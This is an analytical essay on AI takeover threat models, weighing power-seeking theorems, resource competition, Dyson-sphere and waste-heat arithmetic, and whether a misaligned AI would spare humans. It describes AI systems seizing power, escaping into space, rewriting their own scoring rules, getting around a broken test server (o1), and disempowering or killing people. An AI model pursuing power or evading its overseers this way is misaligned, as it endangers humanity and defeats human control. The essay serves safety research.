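*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) replies to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney thinks there is an element of truth in the claim that artificial agents would pursue power by default, and he tries to state it without assuming rewards that add up over time. He models an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome. The agent maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the outcomes, and we know almost nothing about which outcomes it values.

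In Tarsney's framework, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. He proves that if one position offers everything another does and something extra, the agent is more likely to choose it than the other. If the position widens the range in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1 and will accept a small risk to reach it. He suggests that money, energy and computing power roughly fit this description, since they help with whatever an agent sets out to do, though he admits that this is quite idealised.

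Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank the options in all such choices and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will do. His example works with any number of outcomes from three up. With ten, the agent can either rule out one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely, or raise one outcome's probability to 1/4 and leave each of the others at 1/12.

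- An agent that is easy to please values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0. It gets 1 by ruling out the bad outcome and 11/12 by boosting a good one, so it rules one out.
- An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. It gets 1/9 by ruling one out and 1/4 by boosting the one it wants, so it boosts.

Neither option gives more power in a sense that would let us predict the choice without knowing which kind of agent we face.

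This problem largely disappears when an agent can gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent of this kind can do better than that, and Tarsney argues that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. He expects it to tempt most such agents unless they are already close to getting what they want or seeking it has very large drawbacks. He thinks convergence may be of fairly little use for predicting behavior in a world of many rivals, but an AI that can do as it wishes is close to having absolute power, the case where his result is most useful for prediction. The drawbacks would still include anything the AI disliked about taking power.

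### Agents that change their own goals

An AI that might drop its goal might also stop gathering resources. Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, argues that a superintelligence designed by humans would do this. His example is a program that solves a sliding-block puzzle and can edit its own scoring rule, which starts as 100 minus the number of steps taken. The best ordinary solution scores 98, but the program can beat this by rewriting the rule so that every state scores infinity, and it then has no reason to move another block.

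The conclusion follows only if the AI wants a high score rather than an ordered puzzle. An AI that wants paperclips would judge a rewrite of its scoring rule by how many paperclips it led to, and reject it. Even on Menezes' account, the AI is dangerous until it is clever enough to defeat the protection on that rule, and before then it might start an evolutionary process that never settles down.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, which contradicts both Bostrom and Gallow. If they are right, we can't be sure that an AI will still have the same goal next year. But their argument is about goal preservation, and an AI that changes from one ambitious goal to another would have a use for resources under both.

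### Goals that a little would satisfy

An AI might keep acquiring resources even if its goal seems to need very few. In a footnote, Bostrom considers an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there really are 32 and that each meets the specification, and then to check again. Each test adds less certainty than the one before, but the AI keeps acquiring resources for more tests as long as no other action would serve its goal better.

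Limiting the goal is not enough to limit the behaviour. The AI also needs a reason to stop, such as a penalty for using energy, a deadline after which nothing counts, or a rule that 99.9% certainty of success is enough. An agent with the last kind of rule is a satisficer, meaning that it accepts any option that is good enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that a satisficer might build a powerful maximiser to do the work, since that would also be good enough. Satisficing therefore doesn't guarantee safety. But this doesn't make the outcome likely, because a satisficer would also accept a plan with few side effects, and for 32 paperclips such a plan is probably easier to find.

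In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues that developers would replace an easygoing AI. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, the company would count it as a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or some start-up would carry on. He expects training to keep favoring AI that works hard on difficult problems, because such AI makes more money. His example is OpenAI's model o1, which found a way around a broken test server to complete a hacking exercise.

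It seems right that a modest AI would not end AI development, but a system can work very hard on a task that has a definite end. In the hacking exercise, the target was a single piece of text, and getting it completed the task. Stockfish, the chess program Yudkowsky also cites, competes for every pawn but doesn't try to acquire more computers to play on. Companies pay for persistence within a task, and they could get that from an AI that doesn't seek unlimited resources.

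Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that companies even have a reason to avoid such an AI. If maximisers do great damage whenever their goals are slightly wrong, they will also cause smaller problems for their users, who would then prefer something tamer. She describes systems that reliably tidy a house or help a shop make money without searching for strange new ways to do it. This would be harder for an AI meant to cure ageing, since nobody knows how to do that and the AI would have to search for a way. Yudkowsky's answer therefore gives a good reason to expect persistent AIs, but a weaker one to expect unlimited ones. It also depends on there being enough time for an ambitious AI to appear, and on nobody, including the modest AIs, preventing it.

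His other answer concerns the goals of a single AI. Training might leave it with a messy set of a hundred goals. He argues that there will probably be at least one on which the AI can "always do a little better by expending one more erg of energy" (an erg is a tiny unit of energy). One such goal would be enough to make the AI want all the energy the Sun gives off.

Suppose the AI adds its goals together:

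U = B + εR

An AI might have some goals that a small amount of resources can fully satisfy and one unlimited goal that it gives very little weight. Once it has satisfied the limited goals, it can only do better by putting more resources into the unlimited one. Such an AI would keep gathering resources however small that weight is.

The argument fails if the goals combine differently than it assumes. One piece might act as a veto, or the AI's dislike of disturbing its surroundings might outweigh ε. The argument also needs evidence that an unlimited piece is likely. If each of a hundred pieces independently had a 1% chance of being unlimited, the chance of at least one would be about 63%. At 0.1% each, it would be about 10%. Nobody has measured these chances, and pieces from the same training process are unlikely to be independent.

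### More resources, or the ones humans use

An AI that wants more resources does not necessarily want the ones humans depend on. Tarsney points out that power in his sense need not come at anyone else's expense. For example, if friends ordering a pizza would each accept whatever toppings any of the others suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings. He thinks power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

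Grace gives an example of how agents with different goals can end up competing for resources. One agent wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, they are probably rivals.

In Bostrom's example, an AI that calculates digits of pi turns against humans if it expects to get more digits by destroying them than by cooperating. Suppose that taking the resources humans use would advance an AI's goal by *g*, and that the effort, delay and risk would set it back by *c*. An indifferent AI takes those resources if *g* is greater than *c*. Instrumental convergence gives a reason to think that *g* is above zero for many goals, but it doesn't determine how large *g* or *c* is. An AI that wanted unlimited resources might consume the Earth last because other matter was easier to use, or first because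 its factories were already there.

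## How far human and AI needs overlap, and what sparing humans would cost

We can use physics to estimate roughly how much an AI could gain by taking the resources humans live on, though nobody can calculate the exact gain for an unknown AI.

Humans and machines could both use at least five things:

- Sunlight grows human food, and solar panels turn it into electricity.
- Stored energy in wood, coal, gas and uranium heats homes, and it could run computers and factories.
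- Land holds farms and towns, and it could hold mines, power stations and data centres.
- Minerals go into human buildings and tools, and into chips and robots.
- The Earth's capacity to shed heat keeps the climate bearable for humans, and machines need somewhere to put their waste heat.

Even a wheat field takes up land and sunlight that a solar farm could use, so the premise that humans and AI need different things is false as stated. Its defenders have to argue instead that there is enough for both.

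### Taking the Earth as well as the Sun

The usual argument that there are enough resources for both humans and an AI is that the Earth has so little compared with the rest of the solar system. Nate Soares replies in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI could harvest both the Sun and the Earth's living things. He argues that the AI would gain from harvesting the biosphere if it holds more energy than it takes to extract, even though the Sun holds far more. He adds that taking the Sun would be enough to kill everyone, because the Earth would freeze if the AI surrounded the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures most of a star's light.

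This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the size of space alone answers the question. But it depends on the assumption that the AI always has a use for more energy, and it leaves out how much more the Earth would provide.

An AI that built a Dyson sphere around the Sun and left a gap for the Earth's sunlight would lose less than half a billionth of its power. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the Sun's output at about 4 × 10²⁶ watts and the part that the Earth intercepts at about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts. The Earth blocks light over a disc of area πr², where *r* is its radius, while the Sun's light at the Earth's distance *d* has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². With *r* at 6,400 km and *d* at 150 million km, the Earth's share is (r/2d)², or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for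 $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion.

People need only a tiny part of that light. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. The Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight that reaches it and absorbs the rest, 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, which is about 150,000 times what human bodies use. Even if crops turned only 1% of the light they received into food, feeding everyone would take less than a thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

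Leaving a gap in the sphere might not be enough to spare the Earth. Most of the energy the collectors absorb would end up as heat, which they would radiate as infrared. That infrared might keep the Earth from freezing outside a closed sphere, contrary to what Soares expects, but crops would still fail because plants can't grow on infrared. With a gap, the Earth would get its normal sunlight plus infrared from the rest of the sphere, and could overheat. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, finds that life on Earth could survive a sphere of working solar cells only if the sphere extended beyond the Earth's orbit, and that even then the planet would warm. He proposes a partial sphere 2.13 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, which would generate 4% of the Sun's power and warm the Earth by less than 3 degrees. An AI that wanted to preserve the Earth would have to build farther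 out, as in this design, or shade the planet from the extra infrared.

The Earth holds a much larger share of the solar system's rocky material than of its sunlight. The partial sphere would take 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon. The Earth makes up about half the combined mass of the four rocky planets, so an AI that wanted rock and metal close to the Sun would give up a lot by leaving the Earth alone. It might still start with asteroids or Mercury, since lifting material off the Earth takes far more energy. To an AI that counted everything it could ever reach around other stars, the Earth's rock would be as negligible as its sunlight.

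The atoms in human bodies hardly affect how far human and AI needs overlap or what an AI would give up by sparing humans. Eight billion people at 50 kg each have less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass. Yudkowsky's line that an AI could use our atoms for something else is more convincing about the matter around people than about their bodies.

### The energy in living things

Soares also writes that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting the sunlight that falls on it in a day. He warns that he is relying on memory and hasn't done the calculation for years.

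It is easy enough to redo. *A Maximum Subsurface Biomass on Mars from Untapped Free Energy* (2018), which compares possible Martian life with life on Earth, gives a range of 550 to 720 gigatonnes for the carbon in the Earth's living matter. *Towards a Physically Motivated Planetary Accounting Framework* (2019) uses an energy content of 3.5 × 10⁷ joules per kilogram of living matter, on the simplifying assumption that it is mostly carbon. That figure is about right per kilogram of carbon, so the lower estimate gives:

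5.5 × 10¹⁴ kg × 3.5 × 10⁷ J/kg ≈ 1.9 × 10²² J

The Earth absorbs about 1.0 × 10²² joules of sunlight a day, so all living things together store about two days' worth. Soares' figure of ten days is roughly five times too high for the planet as a whole, but it is closer for land. Plants hold about 450 of the 550 gigatonnes of carbon in living things, according to *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume Necessary for the Origin of Life*, and nearly all of them grow on land. An average square metre of land therefore stores about five days of sunlight. A square metre needs about 6 kg of carbon to store ten days' worth, and many forests have more.

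The error doesn't affect his main point, which requires only that a forest contain more energy than it takes to harvest. Heating a house with firewood shows that it does. But the size of the gain depends on how much power the AI already has. If it had all the sunlight the Earth absorbs, burning the biosphere would give it only as much energy as it already receives in two days. If it had only the power that humanity uses now, the same fuel would last about thirty years. A young AI that was short of power would therefore have much more reason to burn the biosphere than an established one. Human bodies would be poor fuel in either case. Assuming 10 kg of carbon each, all of them together contain about as much energy as the Earth absorbs from sunlight in 23 seconds.

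### Waste heat

An AI could also kill people without wanting anything they have. Paul Christiano, the AI alignment researcher who asked for a quantitative comparison in the comments under Soares' essay, considers the by-products of rapid industrialisation wrecking the Earth's climate a more important and more plausible threat than a Dyson sphere blocking its sunlight.

Some by-products depend on the technology. An AI could avoid adding carbon dioxide to the air by running on nuclear fusion instead of coal. Heat is harder to avoid, because nearly all the energy that machines use eventually turns into heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate what this would do to a planet whose energy use kept growing. Waste heat is a minor problem on Earth today. Humanity used about 180,000 terawatt-hours in 2022, an average of 2 × 10¹³ watts, or 0.04 watts per square metre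 of the Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases people have added have a warming effect of 2.7 watts per square metre.

Waste heat would not stay minor if energy use grew enough. The Earth loses heat only by radiating it into space, and it currently radiates nearly as much as it receives. *The Physics of Sustainability* (2025) describes an imbalance of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ watts as small but enough to contribute to temperature changes. An economy using five to fifty times as much energy as ours would produce that much waste heat.

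The Stefan–Boltzmann law tells us how much warmer the planet would get. A surface at absolute temperature *T* radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is a constant. If the Earth absorbs sunlight *F* and machines add waste heat *Q*, the temperature rises until the planet radiates both. With *T₀* for the temperature without the waste heat:

T / T₀ = (1 + Q/F)^(1/4)

Suppose the waste heat is 10% of the absorbed sunlight. The fourth root of 1.1 is about 1.024, so the temperature rises by 2.4%. Seen from space, the Earth radiates like a body at 255 kelvin (−18°C), and 2.4% of that is about 6 degrees. Balbi and Lingam apply the same ratio to the average surface temperature, 288 kelvin, which gives about 7 degrees. Neither figure includes feedbacks such as melting ice, which would leave a darker surface that absorbs more sunlight.

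The formula treats the whole planet as a single point, so its estimates are rough. When Balbi and Lingam used it to estimate warming from waste heat in the most industrialised regions in 2100, it gave 0.36 degrees, while a detailed climate simulation had given 0.44 to 0.54. If anything, the formula seems to underestimate the warming.

Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much energy from sunlight as humanity now uses. Our energy use would have to double about 13 times for its waste heat to equal the absorbed sunlight, but the heat would cause problems sooner. The first two columns below give three thresholds that Balbi and Lingam take from other research, and the other columns follow from the formula.

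| Surface warming | Possible consequence | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Doublings of present energy use | Time at 2% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 degrees | Collapse of biodiversity worldwide | 9% | 9 | 315 years |
| 12 degrees | Large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals | 18% | 10 | 350 years |
| 42 degrees | Loss of much of the planet's liquid water | 72% | 12 | 420 years |

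Twelve degrees of warming would kill an enormous number of people but perhaps not everyone, since some could move towards the poles or live in cooled buildings. After two more doublings, people could not survive anywhere on the surface.

The AI would have less reason to care. A hotter planet makes power stations slightly worse, because the maximum efficiency of a heat engine is 1 − T_C/T_H, where T_H is the temperature of the heat source and T_C that of the surroundings. With a source at 900 kelvin, 12 degrees of warming lowers the maximum from 68% to 67%. So a change in climate that would make much of the Earth unfit for mammals would cost the AI a little over one percentage point of efficiency. (It would also have to cool its computers in warmer air, but engineers already run them in deserts.)

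Solar panels on the ground produce less extra heat, since most of the light they catch would have warmed the ground anyway. Balbi and Lingam calculate that the heat panels add by darkening the Earth's surface is at most about 30% of the power they collect. But panels need space. Asimov Press argues in *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* that a shortage of sunlight won't force people to choose between wild plants and food, but that applies to human demands, which are small. If an AI covered all the Earth's land with panels that turned a fifth of the light into electricity, and an average square metre of land received 185 watts, the panels would supply about 270 times humanity's present energy use. So after about eight doublings of energy use, there would be no land left to farm. That is one doubling before waste heat from other sources would warm the planet by 6 degrees.

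### How fast the growth would have to be

Energy use has grown by about 2% a year since the start of the industrial age. At that rate, an AI would have three centuries to move its factories elsewhere or find another solution to waste heat. Balbi and Lingam mention several, including reflective particles in the atmosphere and giant sunshades in space. Waste heat would threaten people alive today only if energy use grew far faster than any growth on record.

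Some researchers think growth could be very fast. Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth* is an interview with the physicist Damon Binder, who estimated how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. Using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, he found that it could double roughly every year. At that rate, the nine doublings would take about nine years. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times of a week. The first threshold would then be about two months away, leaving very little time to notice the problem and build a sunshade.

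Both interviews also cover physical limits on such growth, and other people doubt that it could be so fast. A reader of *The industrial explosion*, an essay on the same subject, objected that the essay may greatly underestimate how long a solar-powered factory would take to copy itself. A solar panel has to generate as much energy as went into making it before it can contribute to anything new. If that took a year, no AI, however intelligent, could make a solar-powered economy double every week.

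This objection applies more to weekly doubling than to yearly doubling, and it doesn't apply to nuclear power. But nine doublings in a row is a strong assumption, since growth could stall if some material ran short or the AI had all the energy it wanted. Still, if an AI's industry keeps growing on Earth, it will eventually make the planet unlivable for humans, whether or not the AI has any interest in them. Anyone who assumes the side effects would be harmless therefore needs a reason to expect the growth to stop or move into space in time.

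### What a delay would cost

Moving industry into space in time to keep the Earth livable might slow the AI down. Christiano guesses that the delay would be "more like a month than a year", although he admits that this depends on details of how AI development goes. He thinks people who expect an AI to advance extremely fast should expect a delay of hours or days. He guesses that an AI could gain, in total, between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its eventual resources by killing humans.

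Ryan Greenblatt reaches similar numbers in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He expects keeping humans alive would slow the AI's industrial expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. He estimates that it would lose the AI well under a billionth of the resources it would ultimately reach. Both estimates are considered guesses rather than results from a model, and Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort.

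We can use Ord's paper to check how many resources an AI would lose by delaying. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, a few more galaxies move out of reach each year, even for a spacecraft travelling at nearly the speed of light. Ord calculates that the region we could still affect loses about one part in five billion of its volume each year, or about three galaxies out of some 20 billion. In a month, the AI would lose about one part in 60 billion, which is within Christiano's range. It would have to wait five years to lose a whole billionth, so even if Greenblatt's estimate of a month were fifty times too short, his conclusion about the size of the loss would still hold.

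Slower spacecraft would reach fewer galaxies, but Ord finds that the proportion lost to delay is nearly the same at any speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. He warns that his limits depend on the standard model of cosmology. If the expansion of space doesn't keep accelerating, they may not apply, and the proportion lost could be even smaller.

Soares also suggests that energy from the biosphere might help an AI launch its probes sooner and reach more galaxies. By the same arithmetic, the biosphere would save at most two days for an AI that already had all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Those two days are worth about one part in a trillion of the reachable universe, or about a sixtieth of one galaxy. Soares is right that the gain isn't zero, but an AI might easily have reasons to wait longer than two days. Ord points out that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made the spacecraft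 even one part in five billion faster.

All these fractions depend on comparing the Earth with a future that lasts billions of years and spans billions of galaxies. They describe the loss only for an AI that values distant resources as highly as near ones. An AI that valued things 10% less for each year it had to wait would lose nearly 1% by waiting a month, about 500 million times as much as the figure based on Ord's paper. Greenblatt lists this kind of impatience as an exception to his estimate, along with a race between several AIs. Christiano adds that an AI might care about the Earth in particular, for example because it wanted to turn the planet into a giant data centre. An AI that was indifferent to humans would have no reason to accept even a tiny loss to spare them.

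### Preserving the Earth, sheltering people and storing minds

"Keeping humans alive" can mean very different things, and Greenblatt separates three of them by price.

Preserving the Earth, with its climate, oceans and wildlife more or less intact, would take the most resources, though Greenblatt thinks it would probably still take less than a billionth of what the AI has. Sheltering people would take less. The AI could let the oceans boil while it kept humans in sealed buildings with their own food, air and cooling. Scanning people's brains and running copies of their minds on computers, called uploading, would take the least. He estimates that it would need perhaps a trillionth of the AI's resources or less, though nobody knows how to do it today.

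These losses come mostly from delay, because supporting humans would take a trivial amount of power. Suppose each person in a shelter needed 10 kilowatts for everything, which is a hundred times what the body uses and about four times the present average energy use per person. Eight billion people would then need 8 × 10¹³ watts, about one part in five trillion of the Sun's output.

The differences matter because an AI with a slight preference for human survival would presumably satisfy it in whatever way used the fewest resources. Such an AI might keep everyone alive in shelters and still destroy every city, forest and sea. The humans in those shelters would be completely disempowered, since they would depend on the AI even for air.

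People disagree about whether an uploaded person has survived. Greenblatt counts uploading as survival if the person agrees to it, or would agree after thinking it over, and as death otherwise. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he would still say it had killed us if it acted on this by replacing us with an improved imitation of humanity.

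### An AI that cannot leave the Earth

The estimates look quite different if the AI can't reach space, because it then can't move its factories off the planet or use other galaxies to make up for losing this one.

Suppose such an AI ran on nuclear power and decided to limit warming from waste heat to 1 degree. By the formula above, its waste heat could reach about 1.4% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, which would let it use about 80 times as much energy as humanity does now. If its machines could tolerate 42 degrees of warming, its waste heat could reach 72% of that sunlight. Keeping to the 1-degree limit would therefore mean giving up about 98% of the energy it could otherwise use. It could reduce this loss by putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, though these would also take light from crops and solar panels.

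Even then, sheltering people at 10 kilowatts each would take less than a thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. An AI confined to the Earth could therefore spare the energy to keep humans alive, but it might have to give up most of its growth to keep the planet habitable without shelter.

It is uncertain how long an AI would stay confined to Earth. Humans already launch rockets, and an AI free to act as it wished would probably have factories in space long before its ninth doubling on Earth, unless growth was extremely fast. The dangerous period would be between the start of rapid growth and the move off the planet. A few AIs might never leave, because everything they wanted was on Earth.

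The non-competition argument also assumes that the AI would lose less by leaving humans alone than by removing them. A war against humans would take effort and carry risks, but an AI that kept building until the planet was too hot for people would remove them without any extra effort, and would have to plan to spare them. For an AI with access to space, sparing them would probably mean giving up less than a billionth of what it could eventually have. For one that is confined to the Earth, or that cares mainly about the next few years, it could mean giving up a large share of everything the AI wants.

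## Whether a slight concern for humans would be enough

If sparing humans required less than a billionth of an AI's resources, a very weak preference for their survival would be enough. An AI with no such preference would still take that billionth for other uses. For an AI with access to space, a lot therefore depends on whether it has a tiny concern for humans or none at all, and people who agree about the physics still disagree about this.

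### The billionaire and the 77 dollars

Yudkowsky compares the Earth's share of sunlight to $77 of Bernard Arnault's fortune. Arnault, a luxury-goods billionaire, has $170 billion, but he won't send you $77 merely because he can afford it. Even if he spent $77 each on things chosen at random, he would run out of money after about two billion of them, and there are far more things than that he could pay for.

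The comparison refutes the argument that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone, even if they care nothing about humans, because the solar system is so large. It doesn't show that they will care nothing about humans. Yudkowsky himself says that Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie "if he wanted to", and that whether he does depends almost entirely on his wanting to and very little on his fortune.

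Wealth greatly reduces how much a person has to care about a cause to give it money, though it doesn't supply the motive. Giving $77 takes a great deal of concern from someone with $100 but hardly any from someone with $170 billion.

### The case that AIs would care a little

In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. He thinks people would spend far more than that on many things they care about only slightly, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

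Christiano made the argument at more length in an exchange with Soares, which is reproduced in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* (2024), a post on the online forum LessWrong that also collects other people's answers. Christiano defines kindness as caring whether the weak agents who happen to exist get what they want. He measures it by the share of its resources that an agent would spend on this, and puts the human share above a millionth. If he is right, an AI could be a thousand times less kind than humans and still be willing to give up a billionth of its resources.

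Christiano expects training to produce messy preferences with many parts. The more varied the parts are, the more likely it is that at least a trillionth of them are kind. Training does little to remove such a small amount of kindness, because that amount hardly affects performance. Training also favours kindness in some ways, since developers have AI systems imitate human writing and reward them for at least appearing kind.

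Yudkowsky replies that human kindness depends on about ten accidents of our history that an AI wouldn't share, including our need to trade favours and our habit of using empathy to predict other people. Christiano thinks such a long list makes kindness look less like a fluke, because other minds would probably have their own lists of accidents that could lead to it. He also denies that we are treating a human quirk as universal, as we would be if we expected an AI to like art because humans do. He argues that any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether that AI would be kind.

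This is a good reason not to be nearly certain that an AI would have no concern for humans. It is a weaker reason to expect concern from any particular AI, because we have only one example of a highly intelligent species. Christiano accepts that humans evolved their kindness before they were very clever, while developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. If kindness is a serious disadvantage during enough of that training, he expects it to disappear.

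Roger Dearnaley, who answered the LessWrong post, argues that a language model trained on human text starts with roughly the range of kindness found in that text, and that further training can make it more or less kind. Another reader objected that a model can write kind things without preferring to be kind. A chatbot's politeness is therefore limited evidence of how a more intelligent AI would treat humans, although learning human concepts of kindness may make a model more likely to acquire that preference.

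Human behaviour gives some grounds for pessimism too. Humans drove many species extinct while spending much more than a trillionth of their resources on things they cared about only slightly. Their general kindness did not protect animals that few people thought about. Humans would be harder for an AI to overlook, though, since they built it and wrote most of what it learned from.

### Two meanings of caring slightly

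A reader of Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a small share of your resources on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 buys only peaches unless he wants variety, rather than buying one apple in every hundred purchases.

Suppose that an AI's goals come to this:

U = G + kH

Suppose an AI wants to use as many galaxies as it can but also places some value on human survival. It would spare humans only if it valued their survival more than the galaxies it would lose by sparing them. By Ord's figures, a month's delay would lose it about a quarter of a galaxy, or 25 billion stars if a galaxy has 100 billion. If sparing humans caused that delay, an AI that valued humanity as highly as a billion stars would let humanity die.

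Greenblatt has a different kind of concern in mind. He means caring enough to give up something like a billionth of your resources, however large that amount turns out to be. A standard formula from economics has this property:

U = (1 − w) log *x* + w log *y*

Here *y* is what the AI spends on humans and *x* is what it spends on everything else. The AI does best by always spending a share *w* of its resources on humans, so the amount grows as it gets richer. If *w* is more than the share needed to spare humans, they survive.

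The logarithms make each extra galaxy worth less than the one before, but Greenblatt says his argument doesn't depend on this assumption. He points out that people care about more than the final arrangement of matter. Even fairly utilitarian people, who judge actions mainly by the total good they produce, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

His critics think this is a human peculiarity that a superintelligence would be unlikely to share. One of them estimated that the matter needed to keep a person comfortable could do as much computing in one second as all of today's computers could in three billion years. Another suggested that the AI might have a vast number of other slight concerns, each with as good a claim on its resources as ours, so our share would be too small to justify the delay.

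An AI that chooses actions only by adding up their outcomes would behave as the critics say. But it isn't clear that training produces such an AI. Much of the human writing it learns from treats killing for gain as forbidden, however large the gain. The AI might learn this as a rule about its own conduct, in which case the number of galaxies at stake would matter much less.

### Caring about the wrong thing

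Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". He means concern that would last once the AI had become extremely capable and thought through its own values. He accepts that if it spent a trillionth of its resources on existing people in exactly the right way, they would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future, but he doubts that it would spend them in that way.

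An AI might grant everybody's wishes, and only the most careful people would avoid destroying themselves with theirs. It isn't obvious whether an AI that tried to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up. Soares also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop into creatures that understood friendship.

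*Niceness is unnatural* argues that human niceness is full of detail and that a very different mind would fill in the details differently. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares admit that humans can care a little about almost anything. For example, their book describes aliens who care about the number of stones in a nest, and they expect at least one reader to bring forty-one stones indoors to prove a point. But they mostly doubt that AIs will pick up preferences from whatever concepts appear in their training data.

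An AI might also care about something that only resembles us, and it could then get what it wanted even if all the original humans were dead. For example, it might replace us with an improved imitation of humanity, which Soares would count as killing us. Oliver Habryka, who helps to run LessWrong, speculates that a language model's ideal human might be a mind far better than ours at producing internet text. A reader of Greenblatt's notes compared such a substitution to satisfying the wish for a pet with a plush toy.

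Habryka expects the concept of kindness to change as an AI learns more. Someone from a pre-modern society might be shocked that people today do nothing for the spirits that make plants grow. We do nothing for them because we stopped believing that the concept described anything, not because we became crueller. Habryka thinks a superintelligence could come to regard "the preferences of existing weak agents" in the same way.

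Christiano answered that when people try to help some creatures and find out that the creatures dread the help, they usually try something else. They don't need a full theory of what the creatures would want after ideal reflection. Vladimir Nesov, another participant, suggested that the simplest form of slight concern is to leave the weaker party alone.

For the question of survival, this reply seems strong. Soares's examples show how badly an attempt to give people a good future could go, but staying alive is a much lower bar, and most people would tell an AI that they wanted to. Soares himself moved a little. The exchange made him take more seriously the possibility that a misaligned AI would keep existing humans and warp them in some direction that it preferred. He gave this at least one chance in a thousand. (Greenblatt counts it as death if the AI changes someone into an extremely different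 person without their informed consent.)

Habryka's objection is harder to answer, because nobody has observed a mind reflecting at that level. Greenblatt thinks that most humans, however long they reflected, would still want to preserve people who wished to go on living. This is evidence about an AI only if the AI's values started out fairly close to ours.

### Weak preferences that go against humans

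A slight preference could also be hostile. Christiano notes that so few resources are at stake that even a tiny preference in either direction outweighs them. An AI that mildly disliked humans might eliminate them even if it had no use for anything they owned.

Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely but possible. Humans appear throughout an AI's training, so it could end up with specific wishes about them. But he expects most AIs to replace such wishes with something more general on reflection.

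The preference needn't involve dislike of humans. One of his readers listed other slight wishes that an AI might have for the Earth, such as making it beautiful, saving its ecosystems or filling it with rewarding work for a personal assistant. Acting on any of these could kill everyone. Greenblatt replies that an AI could do what it liked with the planet and still keep people alive elsewhere using few resources. That works if the AI also has some wish to keep them alive, but otherwise a slight wish to improve the Earth gives it another reason to remove them.

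Developers reward friendly behaviour and punish hostile behaviour, which makes slight goodwill more likely than slight malice. It is less clear that goodwill is more likely than an unrelated goal that happens to be incompatible with human survival.

### Rewards from aliens and simulators

An AI that cared nothing about humans might still spare them if somebody else would reward it for doing so.

In the simplest version, an expanding AI might eventually meet an alien civilisation that wanted humans to exist and would trade the AI resources it could use for its own goals in exchange for them. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, and Yudkowsky sometimes mentions the possibility too.

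But what the AI kept would depend on what alien buyers wanted. Some might want living people, while others might want only an accurate record to study. A reader of Greenblatt's notes argued that stored minds would appeal to the widest range of buyers, since the AI could rebuild humanity later for anyone who wanted it alive. The AI would also have to choose before it knew whether any aliens existed. Greenblatt answers that keeping people physically alive takes only slightly more resources, and that buyers who care about humans will probably care about what humans want. Trade with aliens seems a fairly good reason to keep a copy of humanity, but a weaker reason to keep people alive.

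Another version relies on simulations. David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, traces the idea to a message that Rolf Nelson posted in 2007 and turns it into a concrete plan:

1. If humanity succeeds in building an aligned superintelligence, it later runs many simulations of societies that are about to build AI. They are realistic enough to fool a young AI.
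2. When a misaligned AI takes over one of these simulated worlds, the simulators watch what it does.
3. If it leaves people free on their Earth and rewrites its own code so that it will never harm them, the simulators give it ten real planets. If it doesn't, the best it can expect is a server to run on.

A misaligned AI that took over the real Earth couldn't tell whether it was in one of the simulations. Let *p* be the probability that it is, *g* the reward for sparing humans there, and *c* the cost of sparing them if the world is real. An AI that simply wants as many resources as possible spares them if:

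p × g > (1 − p) × c

Matolcsi assumes a reward of ten planets for sparing humans and a loss of one planet for doing so. The AI should then spare humans if *p* is more than one in eleven, or about 9%.

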